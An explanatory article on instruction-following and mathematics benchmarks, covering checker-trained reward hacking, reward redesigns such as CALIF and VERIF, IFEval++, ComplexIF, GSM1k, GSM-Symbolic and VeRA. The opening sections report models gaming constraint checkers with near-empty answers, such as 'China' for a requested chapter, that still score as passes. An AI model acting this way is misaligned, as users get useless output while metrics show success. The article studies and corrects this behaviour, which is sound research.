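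This is reward hacking, since the model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. It is also an example of Manheim and Garrabrant's causal mechanism.

A possible objection is that a strict constraint is bound to make an answer worse. A recipe that never repeats a word will be a poor one, and a judge who ignores the constraint will mark it down. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) provides data that help to answer this. The team, which includes a co-author of the IFBench paper, trained five model set-ups on 95,373 prompts released by Pyatkin and colleagues. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

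Yoon and colleagues then looked only at prompts where the model satisfied the constraints both before and after training. Quality still fell by 1.3 points. The model had already been meeting the same constraints, so the decline must come from the training. Quality fell by 2.1 points on prompts where the model had failed before and now passed.

In the study by Yoon and colleagues, constraints on words showed the largest rise in compliance and the largest fall in quality, and answers became much shorter. A short answer that doesn't address the request can satisfy many constraints, including ones the model wasn't trained on. Some of the gains on IFBench that look like generalisation to new constraints may therefore come from a general tendency to neglect the task. Tülu 3 also improved most on constraints on words, from 7% to 48%.

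Leading models sometimes do the same. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request that it answered well without any added constraint, with a quality score of 9.3. When they also required the response to contain exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which IFBench counts as a success.

Training on the checkers can also change how a model approaches other tasks. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping* describes models that trained on IFTrain and then attempted problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They increasingly began with an answer instead of a derivation, and solved fewer problems even with 32 attempts at each. Changing how their responses began affected whether they solved the problems, so the models may have kept much of their mathematical ability but begun their responses in ways that didn't use it.

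### Putting quality back into the reward

The obvious remedy is to reward good answers as well as compliant ones. Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that scores general answer quality. If $V$ is the reward from the checkers and $S$ the quality score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

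The threshold of 7 is close to the second model's average score.

With this reward, Tülu 3 scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval 2, almost as high as before the training. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the loss in instruction following as slight. The loss was moderate on IFEval, where the model scored 86.1% instead of 92.2%, but its IFBench score fell from 44.6% to 30%, which erased about three-quarters of the gain. The run with the mixed reward may have been shorter, so the true trade-off could be somewhat better.

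Other researchers have changed the reward. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) gives a reward only if the answer passes both the constraint checks and a separate check that it does what the user wanted. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, uses a reasoning model to judge requirements such as style and content, and averages the two results. With this reward, an early version of Tülu 3 improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9% to 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2.

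Better compliance therefore does not have to mean worse answers. But that version of Tülu 3 had not yet been trained on preference data, and its AlpacaEval score was low to begin with. Another model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gained 16 points on IFEval and lost about one point on AlpacaEval.

Yoon and colleagues avoid using a second model. They start from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and an answer $y$,

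$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y) \times p(y \mid x)$$

The checkers measure only the first factor on the right, the probability that the answer satisfies the constraint. The second factor is how likely the answer would be as a reply to the request alone. The method, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate this second factor.

Simply rewarding likely answers fails because repetitive text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on a small model, the average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality halved. CALIF therefore gives a bonus only if the answer is at least as likely as one the original model wrote with the constraint, but no more likely than one it wrote without the constraint. Answers above this range earn no reward at all.

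CALIF raised the average IFBench score from 27.0% to 34.6%, while quality stayed at about 4.6. This 7.6-point gain is less than half of the 18-point gain from training on the checkers alone. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, models trained with CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while models trained on the checkers alone did so in only 14.

### LIFT and requirements on content

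Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs wrote tasks that specify what the answer should contain. A typical task in LIFT-Bench asks for a document on a topic such as the Ice Hockey World Championships and supplies an outline. Each constraint applies to one section. For example, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and describe the first official championship. A program checks the first two requirements, and a language model judges the third.

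Programs and a language model generated the tasks from Wikipedia topics. LIFT-Bench has 784 tasks, and its training counterpart, LIFT-Train, has 34,258 on other topics. Following the outline counts for 10% of the score, and the other constraints together make up the rest. Training uses the same score as the reward.

An answer with perfect formatting and no real content could earn something like half the reward, because the tasks draw similar numbers of checkable and judged constraints and it would satisfy the checkable ones. Goldstein and colleagues say it would earn almost nothing, which seems too strong. The judge is also lenient, and accepted 45 of the 78 passages that human annotators said failed a requirement. But a model still earns considerably more if it writes the document.

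Goldstein and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and another on LIFT-Train, for 180 steps each.

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

This is close to the two-copy comparison that would separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty. The IFTrain copy scored 15 points higher than the other copy on IFBench and 37 points lower on LIFT-Bench. Each copy improved greatly on the test that resembled its training and very little on the other test, so the difference comes from familiarity.

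The last two rows are benchmarks that neither training set imitates. One of them, AdvancedIF, grades answers against expert-written criteria. IFTrain lowered the AdvancedIF score by 1.8 points and LIFT-Train raised it by 0.9. Goldstein and colleagues take this as a sign that LIFT-Train leads to less reward hacking, but differences this small between single training runs could be due to chance. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports a larger effect from about 900 training examples with expert-written criteria. Qwen3-4B's AdvancedIF score rose from 34.1% to 40.1% for single requests and from 22.5% to 34.9% for obeying a developer's standing instructions. This is a different model, so the results are only roughly comparable.

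Answer length is much better evidence of reward hacking. On held-out prompts, the IFTrain copy's median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of its answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. For example, the model got full marks for answering "China" to a prompt that asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times.

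The median answer of the LIFT-Train copy stayed between 389 and 534 words, and none of its high-scoring answers was that short. LIFT-Train's tasks ask for whole documents, which could explain the difference even if the reward had no effect. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on LIFT tasks that had no outline and looked more like IFTrain's prompts. These answers did not collapse either, which supports their explanation, although the topics still differed.

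### Constraints on a section and on the whole document

LIFT-Bench also includes tasks without an outline, where every constraint applies to the whole document. Models rank differently on the two kinds of task.

| Model | Section-level constraints | Whole-document constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
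| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on section-level constraints but fifth on whole-document ones, while Qwen3.8 rises from seventh to third. The whole-document scores have a margin of error of about 0.03, so they don't reliably separate third through sixth place. But GPT-5.5 clearly scores below Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on whole-document constraints.

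Training on one kind of task carried over only partly to the other. On whole-document tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 0.60 before training, 0.81 after training only on section-level tasks, and 0.90 after training on both. On section-level tasks, it scored 0.69 before training, 0.80 after training only on whole-document tasks, and 0.92 after training on both.

Benchmarks usually test constraints on the whole document, and Goldstein and colleagues know of no instruction-following benchmark besides their own with section-level constraints. Yet eight of the nine models did better on section-level constraints than on whole-document ones, so a kind of task can be almost absent from benchmarks without being a weakness of the models.

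## Rewording and combining familiar constraints

LIFT-Bench changes which part of a document a constraint applies to. IFEval++ instead rewords IFEval's prompts or alters a detail in them, and ComplexIF spreads IFBench's constraints over a conversation. Scores fall on both IFEval++ and ComplexIF, but much of the drop comes from the scoring, which gives a model credit only if it passes several checks at once.

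### How many combinations the benchmarks test

*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* gives the number of constraints per prompt. In IFEval, 305 prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three. The number of possible combinations is much larger. With 25 templates there are

$$\binom{25}{2} = 300 \text{ pairs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \binom{25}{3} = 2{,}300 \text{ triples}$$

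so the 57 prompts with three constraints cover at most 2.5% of the triples. IFEval covers pairs better, with up to 179 of the 300 in its two-constraint prompts and some more inside the triples. IFBench's 44 two-constraint prompts cover at most 2.7% of the 1,653 pairs that its 58 templates allow.

Some of these combinations are impossible. An answer can't be both all capitals and all lowercase. One IFBench constraint puts every word on its own line, and another bans whitespace, which includes line breaks. Such conflicts are easy to miss. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* lists six IFEval prompts with incompatible constraints. Excluding impossible combinations would raise each benchmark's coverage somewhat above these percentages.

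Low coverage matters only if models have trouble combining constraints they can satisfy separately. Fifty-seven triples are too few to give much evidence about whether they do.

### IFEval++ and its cousin prompts

Researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group introduced IFEval++ in December 2025. They wanted to know whether a model that passes an IFEval prompt also passes close variants of it, which they call cousin prompts. A language model wrote nine cousins for each of the 541 prompts, three of each type. For a prompt that asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well, the types look like this:

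- *Rewording.* The cousin asks for the same post, with the same minimum length, in different words.
- *Distractor.* The cousin adds a compatible constraint that doesn't count towards the score, such as plain text with a blank line between paragraphs.
- *Changed constraint or task.* The cousin asks for around 450 words instead. Some constraints, such as JSON format, have no blanks to fill, so the language model changed the task.

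Before generating the cousins, the researchers repaired at least 49 of the original prompts. Most repairs spelled out a requirement that had been implicit in the checker, for example that an answer in capitals must be in English.

They then had GPT-5-mini read each cousin together with the code that would score it and flag any that looked flawed. In trials on 3,900 prompts with deliberate errors, it missed only five. Accidental errors may be harder to spot, though, and the scoring magnifies their effect. If 1% of the cousins were faulty, about 9% of the groups would contain at least one, and no model could be expected to pass those groups.

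A pilot experiment had suggested that small changes matter. The researchers took 48 prompts with a word limit and varied the number from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, and whether the limit was a minimum, a maximum or an approximate length. This gave 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fluctuated between neighbouring values. For example, changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. Approximate lengths were the hardest.

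Any answer that fits within 600 words also fits within 610, so difficulty can't explain that change. At least part of it can be due to chance, because a small change in the prompt can lead a model to write a different text, and with 48 prompts a pass rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The larger Qwen3-32B was unstable too.

The main measure in IFEval++ is reliable@10, the share of groups in which a model passes the original prompt and all nine cousin prompts. The researchers tested 46 models. GPT-5 did best, with 95.9% on IFEval and 78.4% on reliable@10, a relative fall of 18.3%. The largest relative fall was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B, which went from 58.0% to 22.2%.

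The order of the models also changed. Among the 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th on IFEval and 7th on reliable@10. The researchers conclude that reliability is a separate property from accuracy. They may be right, but this example is weak evidence because many of the scores are close together. Qwen3-8B, for example, led Gemma by about 3 points on IFEval and trailed it by about 3 on reliable@10, and either difference could be due to chance.

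### Why ten prompts are harder than one

A model that fails now and then will do worse on reliable@10 even if it doesn't care how a prompt is worded. Suppose GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing any prompt, independently each time. It would pass ten in a row only about 66% of the time:

$$0.959^{10} \approx 0.66$$

GPT-5 managed 78%, which is better than that. The likely reason is that its failures were concentrated in certain groups. In the extreme case it would fail every prompt in 4.1% of the groups and pass every prompt in the rest, and reliable@10 would equal its IFEval score. More generally, if $p_i$ is the chance of passing any prompt in group $i$, the expected score is

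$$\text{reliable@10} = \frac{1}{541}\sum_{i=1}^{541} p_i^{10}$$

When the $p_i$ average 95.9%, this is between 66% and 95.9%. GPT-5's result is within that range, so the drop in its score doesn't prove that it relies on familiar wording.

A better test is to give a model the same prompt ten times. The researchers did this with four models.

| Model | One prompt, once | Same prompt, all ten passed | Ten cousins, all passed |
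|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |

For the three Qwen models, more than half of the fall appears without any change to the prompt. For Llama, it is a little under a third. The remaining 12 to 18 points come with the switch to cousins, so variation in the prompts does seem to matter. Its true effect may be larger, because the repeated runs chose tokens with some randomness, which probably caused some extra failures, while the runs on cousins always used the most probable next token.

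Many of the failures are on prompts the models can handle. When Qwen3-8B could write three answers to each prompt and needed only one to pass, its reliable@10 rose from 58.8% to above Llama's 71.0%.

### Which changes cause the failures

Switching to cousins also changes how hard the prompts are. In the blog-post example, "at least 400 words" becomes "around 450 words", and approximate lengths were harder in the pilot. For constraints without blanks, the language model was told that the new task should typically be more challenging than the original. Failures on these cousins may therefore reflect difficulty instead of unfamiliarity.

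Rewording avoids this problem because the task and the constraints stay the same. The researchers report how often a model passed the original and all three cousins of one type:

| Cousins of one type, plus the original | GPT-5 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 90.4% | 79.5% |
| With a distractor | 86.5% | 72.8% |
| Changed constraint or task | 88.7% | 69.9% |

Rewording the prompts did little harm to scores. Qwen3-8B passed 87.6% of the prompts on one try and 71.0% on all ten identical tries, so its score for passing four identical tries would fall between those figures. Its 79.5% on reworded prompts also falls between them, and may be no lower than repetition alone would produce. IFEval already varied the wording of its constraints, and on this evidence models don't depend much on one phrasing.

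Distractors give the best evidence that combining constraints matters. The scored constraints and the number of tries are the same as for the reworded cousins, but GPT-5 scores 4 points lower and Qwen3-8B scores 7 points lower. The extra instruction made the models a little less reliable at following the original ones. Some distractors may also have conflicted with the original constraints in ways that GPT-5-mini didn't detect.

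The researchers also break down the results by constraint for six strong models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the averages for some of the constraints and how often IFEval uses each one.

| Constraint | Uses in IFEval | Single prompts passed | All ten passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 37 | 99.1% | 96.0% |
| Labelled sections | 14 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| No commas | 66 | 97.9% | 86.6% |
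| Number of words | 52 | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| JSON | 17 | 92.5% | 56.8% |
| All capitals | 25 | 79.7% | 38.7% |

How common a constraint is in IFEval does not reliably predict how well models follow it, which matches the results of Dussolle and colleagues. Word limits, for example, are common and cause many failures. These failures also tended to fall in the same groups, which suggests that some tasks make a word limit hard to meet however the prompt is phrased. JSON failures were more spread out across groups, since the models passed more individual prompts with JSON than with word limits but fewer complete groups. This comparison is rough because there are only 17 JSON groups.

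The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on successful answers to about 6,600 further cousins of IFEval's prompts, which raised its reliable@10 from 35% to above 45%. Training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, slightly lowered it. The researchers take this as a sign that closely related examples improve reliability. But the training prompts were cousins of the same 541 originals, and the team had removed only exact copies of the test prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the model became more reliable in general or improved only because it had trained on near-copies of the test.

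### Giving the model a role

Users often ask a model to answer as a doctor or a lawyer. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested whether assigning a role affects how well models follow IFEval-style constraints. They took requests from real chat logs, added the constraints, and ran each request with and without the role. In one pair, the request is for Python code to predict sepsis, in exactly eight sentences and with a set closing phrase. The two versions differ only in the words "as a data scientist".

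The role lowered strict accuracy in all eight models, by 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. The task and the constraints stayed the same, so harder items can't explain the drop. Longer answers can't either, since adjusting for length barely changed the effect. With a role, most of the models gave more expert detail and more complete procedures. Accuracy fell most for constraints on the body of the answer and less for those on its outer format. One plausible reading is that the role gives the model a second standard for a good answer, which it follows at the expense of the constraints.

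The effect probably depends a lot on the set-up. In the study by Ji and colleagues, each request led to a conversation of three to five turns with a simulated user, whose later messages could differ between the two versions. The IFEval++ researchers instead put a description of the user in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. These descriptions lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%. One description that clearly hurt Qwen3-8B had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the largest loss in the study by Ji and colleagues.

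### ComplexIF

In *ComplexIF*, from November 2026, constraints accumulate over a conversation. Its main part reuses 54 of IFBench's 58 constraint templates in 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints and four to ten user turns. These constraints count as familiar because by then they had been public for more than a year and leading models scored above 80% on IFBench itself.

The researchers built each task in several steps:

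1. A language model took a request from an existing dataset and removed any constraints on the output, leaving only a topic.
2. A program drew up to three IFBench constraints and filled in their blanks.
3. A language model played the user. It planned a conversation about the topic and worked the constraints into different turns, the first of them always in the opening request.
4. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 played the assistant.
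5. The same strong model then wrote up to eight final answers. The researchers kept the task only if at least one answer satisfied every constraint.

The tested models receive the finished conversation and write only the last reply, which must satisfy all the constraints. In one task, the user asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two turns later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must become the first word of the next. Finally, the user asks for a more timeless version without repeating either rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed, but Claude Opus 4.6 failed because one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light".

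The solvability filter in the last step removes contradictory combinations, but it also changes the mix of constraints. After the researchers applied it and dropped some unusable tasks, each constraint type had between 1 and 113 tasks, and about 65% of the tasks had only one constraint. The researchers therefore capped each type at 50 tasks and favored tasks with more constraints, which cut the single-constraint share to 46%. The cap can't add tasks for the rare types, some of which are probably rare because even GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 seldom satisfied them.

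Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first of 14 models, solving 48.4% of the tasks, while the average was 25.1%. The closed models could reason before they answered and most of the open ones could not, so the ranking partly reflects this difference. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5 27B rose from 22.3% to 37.6%, above Claude Opus 4.6's 31.5%.

### What each added constraint costs

The researchers conclude that ComplexIF is hard mainly because models must satisfy several constraints at once. Pass rates do fall steeply as constraints are added. With three constraints, most models pass about a third as often as they do with one, and the two Gemini models pass about half as often.

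Such a fall can occur even if models have no special difficulty combining constraints. If a model satisfies each constraint with probability $q$, independently of the others, it satisfies all $k$ constraints with probability $q^k$. The table shows the average of $q^k$ across models, using each model's single-constraint pass rate as $q$.

| Constraints in the task | Tasks | Average pass rate | Expected from independence | Individual constraints satisfied |
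|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | – | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 20.5% | 12.3% | 40.1% |
| 3 | 215 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 37.6% |

In both cases, the models scored about 8 points higher than they would have if failures on the constraints were independent. The researchers report smaller margins of 3 and 6 points, apparently because they start from the rates in the last column. Their explanation for the margins is that some tasks make every constraint hard, so failures tend to occur together.

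The filter is probably another reason. Suppose the strong model satisfies a hard constraint in 10% of its answers and an easier one in 50%. It will then solve a task with only the hard constraint at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time. If the task has both constraints and they are independent, this drops to 34%, and with two hard constraints it drops to 8%. Hard constraints therefore pass the filter more often alone than in combination, so the constraints in combined tasks are easier on average. The last column fits this, since models satisfied individual constraints more often in tasks with two or three than in tasks with one.

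The filter makes adding constraints appear to lower scores less than it would for combinations drawn at random. It may also hide a real difficulty in combining constraints, because it discards the combinations that a strong model could not satisfy in eight attempts. A fairer experiment would test each constraint in a fixed, compatible set both alone and together with others, on the same topics. The distractors in IFEval++ come close to this, and they lowered scores by a few points.

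A comparison with IFBench also suggests that combining constraints is only part of the difficulty. Seven open models averaged 39.3% on IFBench and 21.8% on ComplexIF, a gap of 17.5 points. They averaged 29.8% on ComplexIF tasks with a single constraint, so more than half of the gap exists even when no constraints are combined. The different mix of constraint types or the conversation may account for this.

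The same arithmetic applies to more ordinary requirements. A second part of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks, with an average of 6.8 requirements each, such as a tone or a persona, most of them graded by a language model. The models met 90.6% of these requirements, but met every requirement on only about 65% of the tasks. For tasks with 15 to 20 requirements, the average pass rate was 28.3%.

### Conversation length

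Longer conversations did not make the IFBench constraints harder to follow. Between four and ten user turns, the share of models that solved a task rose by about half a percentage point per turn, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. A fall of more than about 2 points over that range is therefore unlikely. Models also followed constraints from early turns no less often than recent ones, so they did not seem to forget them.

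This result can't show whether a conversation is harder than a single request, because all of ComplexIF's tasks with IFBench constraints have at least four turns. It also doesn't cover very long conversations. The researchers cite SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, where accuracy does fall as the conversation grows, most of all when users keep adding constraints.

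## School and competition mathematics with fresh numbers and wording

A second test that differs from the first mainly in familiarity is easier to write for mathematics than for instruction following, because a researcher can change the numbers in a problem and calculate the new answer. On school problems, the best models lose little or nothing when only the numbers and names change. In one experiment, all 16 models scored lower on rewritten problems from the 2024 AIME competition, by an average of 14 points. A comparison with a less familiar benchmark suggests that the rewriting made the problems only slightly harder.

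### GSM1k, a test rebuilt from scratch

GSM8K is a set of school word problems that a team at OpenAI published in 2021. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all solvable with the four basic operations of arithmetic. Because the problems and their solutions were public and widely used, researchers suspected that models had been trained on the test problems.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. They called the set GSM1k and kept it private so that it couldn't leak into training data.

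GSM1k was carefully designed to match the difficulty of GSM8K. Its problems needed similar numbers of steps and had answers of similar size. When people were shown five problems and asked to pick the one from GSM1k, they were right about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a timed test, people solved about four problems in 15 minutes from either set.

Because GSM1k matches GSM8K in difficulty, a lower score on GSM1k is good evidence of overfitting to GSM8K. The largest drop was 13 points in the first version of the paper and 8 points in the revised one. Models from the Mistral and Phi families dropped the most, at almost every size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models scored about the same on both tests.

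Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger score gaps, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. The relationship was loose, though. One of the models with the largest gaps did not assign the text an especially high probability, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that it had learned GSM8K's solution patterns indirectly, through the model that graded its reasoning during training.

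### Turning a problem into a template

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is expensive, and a private test is little use to other researchers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, used a cheaper method. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each.

Mirzadeh and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about Sophie, who gets out toys for her nephew. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. Sophie then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62, so the tube must have contained

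$$62 - (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 \text{ balls}$$

The template replaces Sophie, the nephew and all the numbers with variables. The blocks, animals and rings can each range from 5 to 100, the balls from 85 to 200 and the total from 100 to 500, as long as the four counts add up to the total. One version has 47 blocks, 26 animals, 58 rings and a total of 243, so the answer is 112 balls, found by the same steps as in the original problem.

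The team tested 25 models, with eight worked examples before every question. They also made versions of the questions with an added clause that doesn't affect the answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
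| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7B (instruct, v0.1) | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |

Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the lower scores. They also hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

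### What the irrelevant clauses did

The drops in the last column were much larger than those from new numbers. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant clause, generally didn't help.

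Most people would count the small kiwis, so this looks like a real mistake. But the team did not release these problems, and it is unclear how many of the other clauses were also irrelevant to the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports an attempt to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses in the same style, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the score.

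On the full set of clauses, scores dropped about as much as in the original paper. On the 117 clauses that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be chance. Better models can't be the whole explanation, because this test used the version of GPT-4o that was available when Mirzadeh and colleagues published. Many of the added clauses were probably ambiguous, and a model that used them in its calculation was making a reasonable guess about what the question meant.

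However, a language model did the filtering, and it may have removed irrelevant but tempting clauses along with the ambiguous ones. A second filter, using Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judgements would be better evidence.

### The dispute over chance

The smaller drops, from new names and numbers alone, led to an argument about statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared each model's score on the 100 original problems with its scores on the 50 new sets. They reported that the original score was on the high side for 21 of the 25 models, often by more than one standard deviation.

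Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. For example, Gemma 2 9B got 87 of the originals right, but a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 79% to 92%, which just includes its 79.1% average on the new versions. Testing each model separately, they found a statistically significant difference (one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time) in only four of the 25. Three did worse on the new versions and one, Llama 3 8B, did better.

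Two of these four results may come from a copying mistake. In the *GSM-Symbolic* results table, the base models of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have the same scores and standard deviations on the new versions of the problems as their instruction-tuned counterparts. On the original problems, the base and tuned scores differ by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama. If the new scores belong to the tuned models, only the results for Phi-2 and Mistral 7B remain.

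Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether models in general did worse. Related models tend to succeed and fail together, so they picked one model from each of seven families, first the largest and then the smallest. They found what they called weak evidence of a general decline. They also noted that scores near 50% vary more than scores near 100%, so the variation between the 50 sets and its growth on harder problems were unsurprising.

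In an appendix to a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they view reasoning differently. They think someone who understands a school problem should solve every version of it, and someone who doesn't should solve none. They therefore care about how often a model solves a new version of a problem given that it solved the original. An ideal reasoner would always do so, but Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed even when only the names changed. In their own test, the drop was significant for nearly all the models they plotted, but they conceded that their results would not be significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues.

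The reply makes a good case that models are inconsistent, but a model can be inconsistent without overfitting. If it makes careless mistakes at random, it will do equally well on old and new problems. The test in the reply also treats the score on the original problems as exact, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test by Ivanova and colleagues makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because it ignores that both scores come from versions of the same 100 problems.

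A fairer approach is to check whether each model's score on the original problems is typical of its scores on the 50 new sets. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% on the new sets, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Its 87% on the originals is 2.6 standard deviations above that average, which would rarely happen by chance. By this measure, about a third of the models did clearly better on the originals, but GPT-4o did not.

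### The re-evaluation of 2026

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. Their statistical model accounts for the pairing by giving each of the 100 templates its own baseline difficulty. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect when considered individually, before any correction for multiple tests. Testing 20 models would produce one false positive on average even if no model had changed.

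They then gave these eight models the same problems in four other prompt formats. One rephrased the worked examples, one split them into sections with headings, and two asked for a short Python program instead of a written solution. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant in any of the four formats.

This could mean that those models relied on the familiar format of the worked examples or, as Długosz and colleagues acknowledge, that they are sensitive to formatting in general. The two formats with written solutions caused Llama 3 8B to give many empty answers and made it much less accurate, so the lack of an effect for that model is weak evidence about what it had learned.

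Larger numbers are another possible cause. Sophie's original problem could never come out of its own template, since the total of 62 and the answer of 14 are both below the permitted ranges. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each problem:

$$\gamma = \sum_{n} \log_{10} n$$

$\gamma$ is about 5.1 for the original toy problem and about 7.2 for the version with 243 toys. The new problems had larger numbers overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded. When the analysis accounted for the larger numbers, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

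Larger numbers probably don't explain the whole drop in scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about 2 points, but the score fell by 8. For Phi-3.5-mini, however, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in the toy problem alone would lower the score by 4.5 points, not much less than its overall drop of 5.9 points.

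Some small models from 2024 did better on the original problems than on the rewritten ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from familiarity. As a control, the team could have also made templates from unfamiliar problems, such as those in GSM1k, with numbers enlarged in the same way. Any drop on those would have come from the rewriting itself.

### How VeRA generates fresh problems

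An experiment from 2026 included such a control, and it used much harder mathematics. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, worked at ByteDance and two universities. They had a language model, GPT-5, do what Mirzadeh's team had done by hand. For each problem it wrote three things:

1. a template like those in GSM-Symbolic;
2. a generator, which is a program that picks valid values for the blanks;
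3. an answer program, which calculates the answer from those values.

One geometry problem from the 2024 AIME involves a triangle with an inscribed circle of radius 6 and a circumscribed circle of radius 13. The line between the circles' centres is perpendicular to the line from the inscribed circle's centre to one corner, and the task is to find the product of the two sides that meet at that corner. For any inscribed radius $r$ and circumscribed radius $R$ that allow such a triangle, the product is $6Rr$, which is 468 here. A new version with radii of 5 and 14 has the answer 420. The wording can change too, and some versions are in Spanish.

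Before using a template, the pipeline ran the answer program on the original values and rejected the program unless it gave the known answer. A language model also checked each new question for contradictions and ambiguity. If either check failed, GPT-5 tried again, up to 20 times. This worked for all 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and cost about $11 per problem. Further versions of each problem were almost free.

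Six auditors with doctoral-level training in science or mathematics then solved the new competition problems without seeing the code. They accepted all 209 problems, so errors in the answer key are very unlikely to explain lower scores.

### AIME 2024 and its control

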